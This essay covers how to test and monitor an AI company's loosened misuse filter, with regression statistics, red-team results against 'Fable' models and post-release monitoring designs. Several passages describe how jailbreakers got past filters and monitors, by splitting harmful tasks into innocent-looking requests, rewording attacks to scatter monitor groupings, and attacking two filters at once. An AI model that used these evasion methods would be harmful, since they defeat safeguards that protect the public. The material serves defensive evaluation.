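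Update A leaves the catch rate at 98%, but 30 known attacks that the old filter blocked now work. The update also blocks 30 attacks that used to work, which does not make up for the new failures because attackers can drop the requests that stopped working and keep those that succeed. Announcing the update makes the new failures more dangerous because it gives people a reason to retry requests that the old filter blocked.

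Update B lowers the catch rate to 96.5% and raises the number of misses from 40 to 70. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two verdicts on the same items, helps to judge whether chance could explain such a change. It ignores the requests on which the versions agree. If b is the number of new misses and c the number of new catches, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

For update B, the statistic is 900/60 = 15. If new misses and new catches were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 15 or more only about once in 10,000 tests. The new filter is almost certainly worse on requests like these. For update A, the statistic is 0 because there are as many new catches as new misses. The test measures only the imbalance between the two, so it can't be used to judge whether 30 new misses are acceptable.

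McNemar's test also assumes that the requests are independent. If 40 of the 45 new misses are rewordings of the same attack, the company has found one large gap and perhaps five small ones, which is weaker evidence of a general decline than 45 unrelated misses would be.

Some flips may only reflect the variation between runs described earlier, so the company should set aside requests that the old version sometimes missed. If the company has changed its rule, it also has to relabel the test requests, or it will count intended changes as mistakes. Only a few dozen flips will remain, so experts can read them all and judge how much harm each could do, since one that let through a request for help with a dangerous virus could matter more than the other 29 together.

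The company should make the same comparison on harmless requests, to check that it has loosened the filter only where it meant to. The filter's verdict may change on thousands of these requests, so reviewers will have to read a sample from each topic. For example, Anthropic meant to keep virology blocked in its August biology update, so a sharp fall in virology blocks would have been a warning even if every request in the sample was harmless.

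### Why a better filter makes new mistakes

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but on different items. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips, where the old classifier was right and the new one is wrong, on 5.2% of images without changing the accuracy. Even replacing an old classifier with a far more accurate one caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

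To reduce these flips, Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training objective. For an item x with the correct label y, the penalty is

[α + β × 1(old model is right on x)] × ½‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖².

The last part measures how far the new model's scores are from the old model's. The weight α applies to every item, and β applies only to items the old model got right. The table shows the results of training the same kind of model twice, using the first as the old version. The old model's error rate was 30.24%, except in the last row, where it was 26.07%.

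| Training method | New model's error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on items the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Imitating the old model equally everywhere | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Averaging 16 models in each version | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the flips with a very small loss of accuracy. Averaging 16 models did even better, but a company would have to run all 16 instead of one.

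Focal distillation suits a filter update because the company wants to keep the old filter's correct blocks and drop its false positives. However, the old filter's decisions must be judged by the new rule, or the penalty will push the new filter to keep blocking what the company now wants to allow. Focal distillation may also help less when the task itself changes. When Yan and colleagues had the new model learn 500 additional categories of image, the method reduced flips on the original categories only from 8.05% to 7.07%.

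A company can also set a firm limit on negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work by Xie and colleagues that aims to make the new model as accurate as possible while keeping negative flips at zero or below a fixed rate. Other researchers keep the old model running and choose between the two models' predictions for each item. An AI company could do this by keeping the old filter's decisions on topics it does not mean to loosen. But it would need a reliable way to recognise those topics, and a disguised request might get past that check too.

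### Old attacks may need only a small change

A filter can keep all its old verdicts on a test set and still become easier to attack. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, studied image classifiers that resist adversarial examples, images with small alterations chosen to cause a mistake. They counted a "robustness negative flip" when an attack program failed to fool the old model by slightly altering an image but succeeded against the new one. The program searched for alterations separately against each model.

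The researchers compared seven published models on 2,000 images. Even when the new model was more robust on average, replacing the old one caused robustness negative flips on roughly 2% to 6% of images. For the ten updates with the most flips, they tried three ways of training the new model further. The table shows the average change compared with switching models without further training.

| Training method | Ordinary negative flips | Robustness negative flips |
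|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Down 1.58 points | Up 11.05 points |
| Focal distillation on attacked images | Down 1.12 points | Up 2.16 points |
| Robustness-congruent training | Down 1.00 point | Down 0.18 points |

Focal distillation gave the best results on ordinary images and the worst on attacked ones. In one update, it cut the ordinary error rate from 12.89% to 5.35%, but the error rate under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. A company that tested only on ordinary images would have seen the improvement and missed the increase in errors under attack.

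The third method, which Angioni and colleagues devised, trains on x′, the most damaging small alteration of each image that an attack program can find. It minimises

γL(y, f(x′)) + αD(f(x′), f_source(x′)) + β × 1(old model is right on x′) × D(f(x′), f_old(x′)),

where L measures error, D measures the distance between two models' scores, and the three weights add up to 1. The new model therefore has to give the right answer under attack, stay close to a robust source model everywhere, and stay close to the old model on attacks that the old model resisted. The method mostly avoids making matters worse, since it removes very few of the robustness flips. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully prevent them, and they tested it only on images.

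The experiment nevertheless suggests that the company should test an updated filter with attacks adapted to it, as well as with old attacks replayed word for word. Replaying old attacks shows only whether those exact requests still fail, and an attacker whose request almost works will try to improve it.

### Known malware that slips through again

Malware detectors are closer to misuse filters than image classifiers are, and they also start missing some of what they used to catch when they are updated. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated detectors every three months with new apps. When they trained a detector only on the newest data in one collection of 75,000 apps, an average of 3.17% of the malware went from caught to missed at each update. Other methods and detectors reached rates of about 6% or 7%. A rate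 of 3% would mean 60 negative flips among the 2,000 requests in the example above, so the invented figures of 30 and 45 are not extreme.

These flips are dangerous because malware authors reuse their work. According to Ghiani and colleagues, a few malware families dominate for years, and malware authors keep producing variants of them. Antivirus programs can use stored signatures to recognise exact copies, but not slightly modified ones. An AI company could similarly keep a list of known jailbreaks, but it would block only exact copies, not reworded versions.

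Focal distillation cut the rate of new misses in that collection from 3.17% to 1.05%, and the overall catch rate barely changed. In a larger collection, based on the *TESSERACT* malware research, it had a serious cost:

| Update method | New misses per update | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 2.92% | 84.89% |
| New data with focal distillation | 1.75% | 81.30% |
| New data and all earlier data | 0.54% | 92.28% |

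A detector updated with focal distillation had fewer negative flips, meaning it missed fewer threats that the old version had caught, but it caught less malware overall. A company should therefore not judge an update by negative flips alone. Retraining on all the earlier data did much better on both measures. Antivirus companies find this impractical because they receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day, but an AI company probably has far fewer confirmed attacks and could retrain on all of them.

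### How much a clean result proves

A new filter that catches every harmful request in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A filter that catches all of 300 requests could still miss about 1% of such requests, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no misses.

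The rule applies separately to each part of the boundary. A company might test 2,000 harmful requests, of which only 40 resemble what the filter newly allows. Even if the filter catches all 40, it could still miss about 7% of such requests. The other 1,960 provide little evidence about this part, because the company did not move the boundary there. A test of a loosened filter should therefore include several hundred requests from the loosened part, even if such requests are rare in ordinary traffic.

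The rule assumes that the 300 trials are independent, which is hard to achieve. If a language model writes 300 versions of ten ideas, a test with no failures may provide about as much evidence as a number of independent trials closer to ten than to 300. The rule also assumes that attackers will send the same mix of requests as the test, but real attackers look for requests that work and repeat them.

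### What the test set needs

Five kinds of request reveal different weaknesses.

| Requests in the test set | Problem they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Past attacks | An old attack works again |
| Fresh variants of past attacks | The filter recognises only the original wording |
| Harmful requests phrased like newly allowed ones | Attackers can hide among the users the loosening was meant to help |
| Tasks split across sessions | No single request looks harmful enough to block |
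| Attacks held back from training | The filter has learned its training examples but not the general pattern |

The past attacks used in testing should include ones that no longer seem common, since attackers may have abandoned them only because the old filter stopped them. New variants of an attack matter most when developers have trained the new filter on that attack. For example, Anthropic trained a filter after the Amazon report, and testing it on variants the developers had never seen would have shown how well it handled similar techniques.

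The third kind is the most specific to a loosening. For each newly allowed use, an expert can write a harmless request and a harmful one that resembles it as closely as possible. The filter should allow the first and block the second. If it treats both alike, it is reacting to topic or tone rather than danger. The expert should also write some harmful requests that claim a newly allowed purpose, such as education or patient care, because attackers can learn from an announcement which purposes are worth claiming.

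To test the filter against harmful tasks split across several conversations, the company has to judge the combined result as well as the separate answers. A filter that checks one conversation at a time may apply its rule correctly each time and still let someone complete a harmful project. If the tests reveal this problem, retraining the filter won't solve it, and the company may need to look for patterns across an account's conversations.

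Developers should keep whole families of attacks out of the training data, since the test is too easy if the filter has trained on similar attacks. They should also hold back the newest attacks, because *TESSERACT* showed that malware classifiers score misleadingly well when they train on samples newer than the ones they are tested on. Once developers have used a test request the filter got wrong to improve it, they should move that request to the training data and replace it with a new one, or they will gradually fit the filter to the test.

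Sorting the test requests into categories helps keep the set balanced. Anthropic's four groups of cybersecurity use, from prohibited to benign, would let a company check whether the filter's misses are shifting from low-risk to high-risk work. The company should also restrict access to the finished set, particularly in biology, because it contains harmful requests and records which ones the filter misses.

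### Red-teaming the part of the boundary that moved

A test set contains only attacks that someone has already thought of. Red-teamers can find others, but if they attack the whole filter, they may spend little time on what changed. The company should assign them harmful tasks close to the newly allowed uses, plus a few from topics where the filter was not loosened. If red-teamers succeed equally often on both groups of tasks, the weakness probably existed before the update.

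The testers should read the planned public announcement before they start, along with any help pages and lists of allowed uses, because attackers will have all of these. For example, a tester who read that Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits would look for ways to get from one to the other. Testers could also mark the sentences that helped them, so the company could consider removing those before publication. Every tester gets the announcement because this test is meant to find weaknesses, whereas the randomised experiment described earlier would measure the effect of the news itself.

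Each tester should attempt comparable tasks against both the old and the new version, because testers' skills differ and comparing different groups' results on the two versions could mislead. The order should be random because testers learn as they go. The company should record how many hours and requests each success took. If the median time to a success fell from 40 hours to 10, the loosening would have made attacks much easier, even if testers eventually defeated both versions.

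The team needs subject experts, who can tell whether an answer would help an attacker, and people skilled at jailbreaks. Testers should be free to use other AI models, as attackers are. They also need enough time. Cunningham and colleagues' hired attackers took 30 hours to find their one serious vulnerability, so an exercise lasting a day or two could easily have missed it.

The company could use Anthropic's severity scale to compare the findings. The scale rates how easily attackers could obtain a jailbreak, how far it takes them beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, and how little effort it takes to turn into an attack. If a jailbreak offers no gain over existing tools, it is classed as informational and scoring stops. Reviewers may raise the final level but not lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public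 in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner can detect it.

Before testing starts, the company should decide which findings would delay the release, because commercial pressure may influence any limits it sets after seeing the results. It might refuse to release a version with any high-severity negative flip, and set a maximum miss rate for the loosened topics. After a repair, different testers should test the filter again, since the original attack may fail only because the developers trained the filter on it.

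### What testers found in Fable 5

Anthropic's extensive tests of its first Fable filter mainly measured how strong it was, since there was no earlier Fable filter to loosen. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports the main results from the model's system card. When nobody tried to evade the filter, it blocked every offensive cybersecurity task in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic then used an automated attacker that could make up to 400 attempts at a task and go back to an earlier point whenever the filter blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

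The tenfold difference is strong evidence that Fable 5 was harder to misuse for these tasks. However, Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and unlike real cyberattacks, and it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones. The comparison also covers each model together with its safeguards, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the filter.

People outside Anthropic tested the safeguards too:

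| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two for specific tasks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | Could not create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited one vulnerability in the Firefox browser |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions, then for some multi-step actions |

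The two task-specific jailbreaks from the public bounty worked on what Anthropic called simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. Two testing companies, 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs, attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with Fable's safeguards, though Trajectory Labs tested an earlier version of those safeguards. Another partner, which SC Media does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on the launch version and got no help with single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or avoiding detection.

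The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, got further with the launch version. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to make the model carry out several harmful steps using software tools, though not a complete long attack. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. The institute cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it took could not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

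The 100,000 bounty attempts are weak evidence of what a capable team could do, because most were probably short and similar to one another, at an average of about 100 an hour. If they had been independent trials with no universal jailbreak among them, the rule of three would put the success rate for each attempt almost certainly below 0.003%. Yet a few skilled testers made substantial progress in two days. Anthropic did not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. Its stated goal was to make them take enough time and effort that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

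### What testers found in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 is more relevant to loosening because its filter let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the filter still blocked these searches in compiled programs because attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source code. The distinction is weaker for open-source software, whose source code anyone can read.

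The new filter flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's main coverage test. This is reassuring, but the test is too easy for the filter to show whether a later version is slightly better or worse. Anthropic also used real traffic to test the two kinds of vulnerability search separately. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive kind than Fable 5 did and performed about as well as Opus 5. On other defensive tasks, such as fixing known flaws and responding to attacks, it blocked much less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

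These traffic tests may have missed the most carefully disguised requests. Anthropic drew the vulnerability searches from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the test could not include any search the probes did not flag. A language model then labelled the requests. If the same disguises caused both that model and the filter to misclassify requests, the filter's mistakes would have counted as correct.

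Anthropic also reran its automated attack test, with tasks that included ransomware, data theft and the exploitation of known flaws. It had removed two tasks since its earlier reports, added seven, and changed the grader, so the new results can't be compared with the 5.4% from June. But it also ran Fable 5 on the revised test and found the two models "comparably robust". Testing both on the same tasks was good practice. A list of the tasks on which their results differed would have been more informative, since two models can have the same average score but fail on different tasks.

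Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. The company reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work, in which the model found and repaired a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had split a harmful task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Fable 5.1 was never given the overall goal, and the filter blocked requests that stated it.

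In four of those ten sessions, the testers produced a working exploit, but only with help from a less capable model that supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce similar results without Fable 5.1. If so, the breaks gave attackers little extra help. The testers could have checked this by attempting the same tasks with the weaker model alone and comparing success rates and time taken, but Anthropic reports only its expectation.

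Two other companies found even less. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 3% on similar harmful questions.

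### What the loosened region still lacks

Gray Swan's second test came closest to covering what the filter update had changed. It used 24 code files, each with a known vulnerability. The automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which Anthropic's policy allows, but it didn't get any working exploits. With only 24 scenarios, the true success rate for exploits could still be as high as 12%. Finding a known flaw in one file is also much easier than finding an unknown one in a large project, and a very capable model might help attackers most with the harder task.

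Tests of the filter can't measure the harm from vulnerability searches that the new rule allows, because the filter makes no mistake when it lets an attacker use Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in source code. The harm depends on how much better attackers do with Fable 5.1 than with the tools they already had. In a test on open-source software, with the models' safeguards off, the underlying model found vulnerabilities in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which already allowed such searches. This suggests that the loosening added little. But the score counts any crash the model could cause, so it may not reflect differences in finding the rare flaws that matter most.

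The same model was far better than Opus 5 at turning flaws into attacks, developing working exploits in 98.0% of trials on an old version of Firefox, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. The filter still blocks exploit development, so the main danger of loosening it may be that users find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and then get help exploiting it through a series of innocent-looking requests. Trajectory Labs' sessions suggest that this is difficult but not impossible. A targeted test would start with a flaw that Fable 5.1 had found and measure how much closer testers could get to a working exploit, with and without a second model.

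Loosening a filter also makes safety depend more on the main model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which had become slightly weaker in Fable 5.1. When Anthropic tested the models without their extra safeguards, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of a wide range of harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. The gap disappeared when Anthropic added the instructions it uses in its consumer app. Programmers who use the model through the API do not automatically get those instructions, so the company should test the filter and the model together in each setting where it sells them.

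Anthropic does not report giving any of these testers the public announcement or asking them to focus on what had changed. Their results are therefore better evidence of the whole filter's strength than of what an informed attacker could do with the loosening. There is even less public evidence for biology. Anthropic's August announcement includes no red-team result for the retrained filter, and the robustness tests described here all concern cybersecurity, so outsiders can't tell from them how well the filter separates a harmful biology request from the medical and educational questions it now allows.

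## Monitoring for exploitation after release

A loosened filter is designed to flag fewer requests, so a fall in flags after release proves nothing about misuse. In the first section's invented example, blocks fell by about 85% whether the new filter caught every harmful request or none. To find out whether attackers are exploiting the change, a company needs a measure that the change does not affect. Anthropic described how it checked its August 2026 biology update before release, but does not seem to have published monitoring results from afterwards.

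### Keeping the old filter running

One such measure comes from shadow scoring, running a second filter on live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. Engineers usually do this with a new system before they rely on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for software that controls computer networks, and advises continuing until the estimated difference in risk between the old and new systems is stable under varied conditions. After a loosening, the company can instead let the new filter make the decisions and run the old one in the background as a fixed basis for comparison.

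If the old filter would have blocked 20% of biology requests in July and 26% in September, people are sending a larger share of the requests it used to stop, regardless of how many the new filter allows. The company must leave the old filter unchanged for the two months' figures to be comparable.

Loosening the filter also changes how honest people use the model. When the old filter blocked someone's question, they might have reworded it three times and given up, adding four flags to the count. Now the same person gets an answer and asks ten follow-up questions, many of which the old filter would also flag. The company should therefore count accounts and conversations as well as requests.

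A second filter can run with little extra computing. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that monitors the main model's internal activity. Running it on one extra processor reduced the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. However, at the threshold used, it could flag up to 5% of harmless sessions, or 50,000 per million. A company could therefore use it to choose what a slower reviewer reads, but not to block requests. A classifier of this kind also works with only one model, so a company that replaces the model may have to retrain the classifier and start a new baseline.

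### Reviewing what the new filter allows

The requests most worth reading are those the old filter would have blocked and the new one allows. In the first section's example, about 170,000 of these are harmless and 2 are harmful. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about an 11% chance of finding either harmful request, compared with 3% if the 10,000 were drawn from everything the new filter allows.

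Reading the 10,000 requests that the old filter scored highest should work better, unless the attacker disguised the request well enough to lower its score. The company therefore also needs a random sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests include nothing harmful, the harmful share is below about 0.1% by the rule of three, which could still be 170 requests.

A language model can read far more than people can, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with the contractor conversations, and experts can then judge what it flags. But an AI reviewer can fail without anyone noticing. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gave three reasoning models only 16 tokens (word fragments) to score each prompt. The models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no valid scores for 100 prompts. Software that treats a blank reply as "safe" would record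 those prompts as safe.

Reviewers should record attempts and successes separately. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that AI monitors flag conversations even when the model refused to help. The company should respond differently to an announcement that attracts many failed attempts than to one that leads to a few successes. It should also hide the dates of conversations from reviewers, because people who expect more misuse after an announcement may find more.

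### Purposes spread over many sessions

Some misuse cannot be detected from any single conversation. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. *Magnet* (2026) argues that monitors should track what a user has got the system to produce over time, instead of inferring the user's intent from each session. Such tracking matters after a filter is loosened because a newly allowed answer may be harmless alone but supply the missing part of a harmful project.

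*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for connections between accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups the request with earlier requests of similar meaning from any account. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together and judges whether they belong to one attack. Few requests reach this last step, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

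With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% with a similar rate of false refusals. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a lower rate of false refusals, the monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%. Real traffic probably has a much higher proportion of harmless conversations. The first section's example has about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

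Six red-teamers who could see the monitor's scores and groups then attacked it for two months. They found that changing an attack's vocabulary could scatter it over several groups, which delayed detection. But the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same trick from different accounts. Grouping could therefore work well just after an announcement, when many people may try similar things. It would be less effective against a lone expert who sends a few requests that look unrelated.

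Other tests of monitoring across sessions are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), by some of the same researchers, found that attackers who split up a task could often still evade a monitor that tracked users across conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also tested split-up tasks, and found that even the better monitors placed their first flag in the harmful part of the work in only 33% to 50% of cases. When the first flag fell elsewhere, an investigator who read only the flagged step could easily dismiss it.

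### Releasing first and announcing later

Anthropic released and announced its August biology update together, so it cannot tell from its traffic alone whether any later misuse came from the change or from the news. A company that wants to separate the two can delay the announcement, as suggested in the first section. The table shows a possible schedule.

| Period | Filter in force | Official news | What a difference from the previous period shows |
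|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | Old | None | Nothing yet: this is the first baseline |
| Weeks 5–8 | New | None | The change effect, plus what people discover for themselves |
| From week 9 | New | Announcement | The announcement effect |

While it monitors the loosened topic, the company should also track misuse on a topic where the filter has not changed. If misuse rises equally on both, something else is probably responsible, such as a new model or a news story. The comparison topic should not be one that attackers would leave because of the announcement. When a company loosens medical questions, for example, people may start presenting virology requests as medical ones. Misuse on virology would then appear to fall, and the comparison would overstate the increase in misuse. A cybersecurity topic might be a safer choice.

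The quiet period before the announcement may end early because honest users can notice the change and post about it, as one did when Microsoft removed its macro block. The company should search for such posts and treat the first widely read one as the start of the announcement period.

The delay also hurts people who gave up on the model, because they don't know that it can now help them understand a lab result or a symptom. Silence can damage trust too. During the backlash against the hidden safeguard of June 2026, Nathan Lambert argued that a model which secretly gives users weaker answers is misaligned, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A quiet loosening should cause less anger because it gives users better answers than they were promised, but the company's help pages would be wrong for a month. The company could state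 as a general policy that it may test filter changes for up to four weeks before announcing them. This would encourage attackers to probe regularly, but the persistent ones already do.

Monitoring a loosened filter for four weeks before announcing the change is unlikely to reveal a rise in serious biological misuse, because few cases would occur either way. The delay could still be worthwhile if reviewers and paid testers used it to find the filter's mistakes before occasional attackers heard about the change. For a small change to a low-risk topic, the benefit probably would not justify delaying the news for honest users.

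### When 60 suspicious requests are no worse than 40

Suppose that reviewers' software marks 40 requests a day as suspicious on a loosened topic. If these requests arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average sits at

40 + 3 × 6.3 ≈ 59.

An alarm set at 59 suspicious requests a day would go off by chance only about once a year before the loosening. When the company announces the change, honest users may return and raise traffic on the topic by half. If nearly all the suspicious requests are honest ones that look alarming, they should also rise by half, from about 40 to about 60 a day. The alarm would then go off on more than half of all days, even if attackers had not changed their behaviour.

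Dividing by traffic removes this effect, since 40 requests out of 20,000 and 60 out of 30,000 are both 0.2%. A comparison topic can account for other influences. In this invented example, the suspicious share rises on both topics:

| Topic and period | Requests a day | Suspicious requests a day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened, before announcement | 20,000 | 40 | 0.20% |
| Loosened, after announcement | 30,000 | 75 | 0.25% |
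| Unchanged, before announcement | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% |
| Unchanged, after announcement | 10,000 | 33 | 0.33% |

The share of suspicious requests on the unchanged topic rose by a tenth. If the loosened topic had followed the same trend, it would have had 30,000 × 0.20% × 1.1 = 66 suspicious requests a day. The other 9 might be due to the announcement. But chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven with two weeks of data from each period, and about one time in thirty with four weeks. A clear answer would take longer with real data, because one person can send many suspicious requests in a day.

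Even a well-adjusted count of suspicious requests can hide a change in attackers' behaviour. Suppose experts would confirm only 4 of the original 40 requests as attempted misuse, and the number of harmless ones rises from 36 to 54 after the announcement. The total is then 58 if attackers make as many attempts as before, and 62 if they make twice as many. That difference of 4 is easy to miss when the count normally varies by nearly 8.

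The doubling is obvious when reviewers count only confirmed attempts, because they would find 224 over four weeks instead of 112. A small team can read 60 flagged requests a day. The company should track the number of confirmed attempts as well as their share of traffic, since an influx of honest users lowers the share without preventing any misuse.

An alarm of this kind may never detect rare, skilled misuse. An expert might send three careful requests in a week. The software would probably mark none of them, because they would read like a legitimate scientist's questions. Even if it marked all three, they would add at most three to one day's count, and the alarm goes off only when the count is 19 above usual. Investigators are more likely to find such a person by following up a tip or examining one account's history than by watching totals.

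### Watching the filter's scores

A company can also watch for changes in the filter's scores without anyone labelling requests. Leong tested an alarm that stores the scores of the first 100 or 200 requests as a reference and compares them with the scores of the latest 100 or 200. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference requests that score x or less, and F_now(x) the same share for the latest requests. The alarm tracks the largest gap between the two,

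D = max |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|,

which statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It goes off when D exceeds a threshold based on 50 streams of harmless requests.

Leong ran 800 tests with four filters and five kinds of change. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as known jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. In 86.8% of the tests, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream with no change. With the smaller window, the alarm took an average of about 40 requests to go off. All the failures involved false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream.

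These streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is a much bigger change than a loosening is likely to cause. In a simulation where only some of the new requests were different, their share had to reach about 20% for the alarm to detect the change at least 80% of the time. The suspicious share in the example above is only 0.2%. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 requests. But on varied harmless traffic, it raised constant false alarms in one run and hardly any extra in another.

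The main alarm's false-alarm rate also rose, from 4.3% to 23.4%, when Leong tested one filter on a mix of harmless material that included code and creative writing. Recalibrating on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. A company can recalibrate before an announcement, but it will not yet have traffic from the honest users the announcement will attract.

The alarm on a filter's scores is weakest against requests that fool the filter, since these get low scores and look like harmless traffic. Leong used 22 attacks that had fooled one filter, and the alarm failed in 38 of 40 runs. A second filter with the same design but a different training history was more useful. It clearly disagreed with the first filter on 46 of 49 attack prompts that had got past the first.

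This is good evidence for keeping an old filter running in the background, because it may still flag an attack aimed at the new version. The protection is weaker if the attacker can study both. In a separate test, the attacker had full access to two related filters. Of the 13 prompts that both filters had originally recognised as harmful, the attack got 6 past both. Outsiders rarely have such access to a commercial filter, but an attack that already worked against the old version may also work against the new one, in which case the two filters would not disagree.

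### Signals from outside the traffic

Evidence from elsewhere can show whether attackers have heard about a loosening and whether they think it helps them.

| Signal | What it could reveal | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Forum talk | When attackers heard the news and what they plan to try | Boasting, or press coverage of the model |
| Prices of accounts and workarounds | Whether getting past the filter has become cheaper | More buyers, or more account bans |
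| Appeals against blocks and bans | New cover stories, or honest users whom the company has wrongly banned | An easier appeals process |
| Bounty reports | Weaknesses that the company's tests missed | Higher rewards, or more publicity |

The company should test a forum claim before counting it as a successful attack, since screenshots can mislead, as the dispute over Pliny's jailbreak showed. Appeals help check the monitoring itself, because if reviewers uphold many of them after a loosening, the account-level monitor may be wrongly flagging returning scientists as attackers. Bounty reports are easier to interpret if they record how long each discovery took, because a larger number of reports may mean only that more people were looking. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it planned to have a team watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

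### Staged release and rollback

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by loosening the filter for a few people first. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access with reduced blocking for vetted security professionals, while the public models keep stricter filters. A company can learn from these users which blocks obstruct real work, but it learns little about attackers who would not pass the vetting.

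Another option is to give the new filter to a random 5% of accounts first. In the example above, those accounts would send about 2 suspicious requests a day, and an alarm set three standard deviations higher would go off only at 7. The trial would therefore reveal a gross mistake in the filter but not a 50% rise in suspicious requests. It also would not keep out a well-resourced group, since an attacker would need to open only 20 accounts on average to get one with the looser filter.

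The company should decide before release what would make it restore the old filter. Once it has announced the change and thousands of users are enjoying it, the pressure to explain away bad news will be strong. The conditions might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed case of serious help towards a biological weapon | Restore the old filter for that topic at once |
| A severe jailbreak that the company's testers can reproduce | Restore the old filter until a repair has passed testing |
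| Confirmed attempts double for two weeks, with no similar rise on the unchanged topic | Stop further stages and investigate |
| Shadow scoring or logging stops working | Stop further stages, and restore the old filter if the fault lasts a day |

The last condition matters because one setting had switched off both blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractors for 11 months. A company that has lost its monitoring may receive no reports of misuse and wrongly conclude that none occurred.

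Shadow scoring also makes a rollback quick, since the old filter is already running and only has to start blocking again. But a rollback cannot retract answers the model has already given, and the old filter may miss attacks that the new one catches. Blocking whatever either version flags would avoid reopening those gaps but would produce more false positives.

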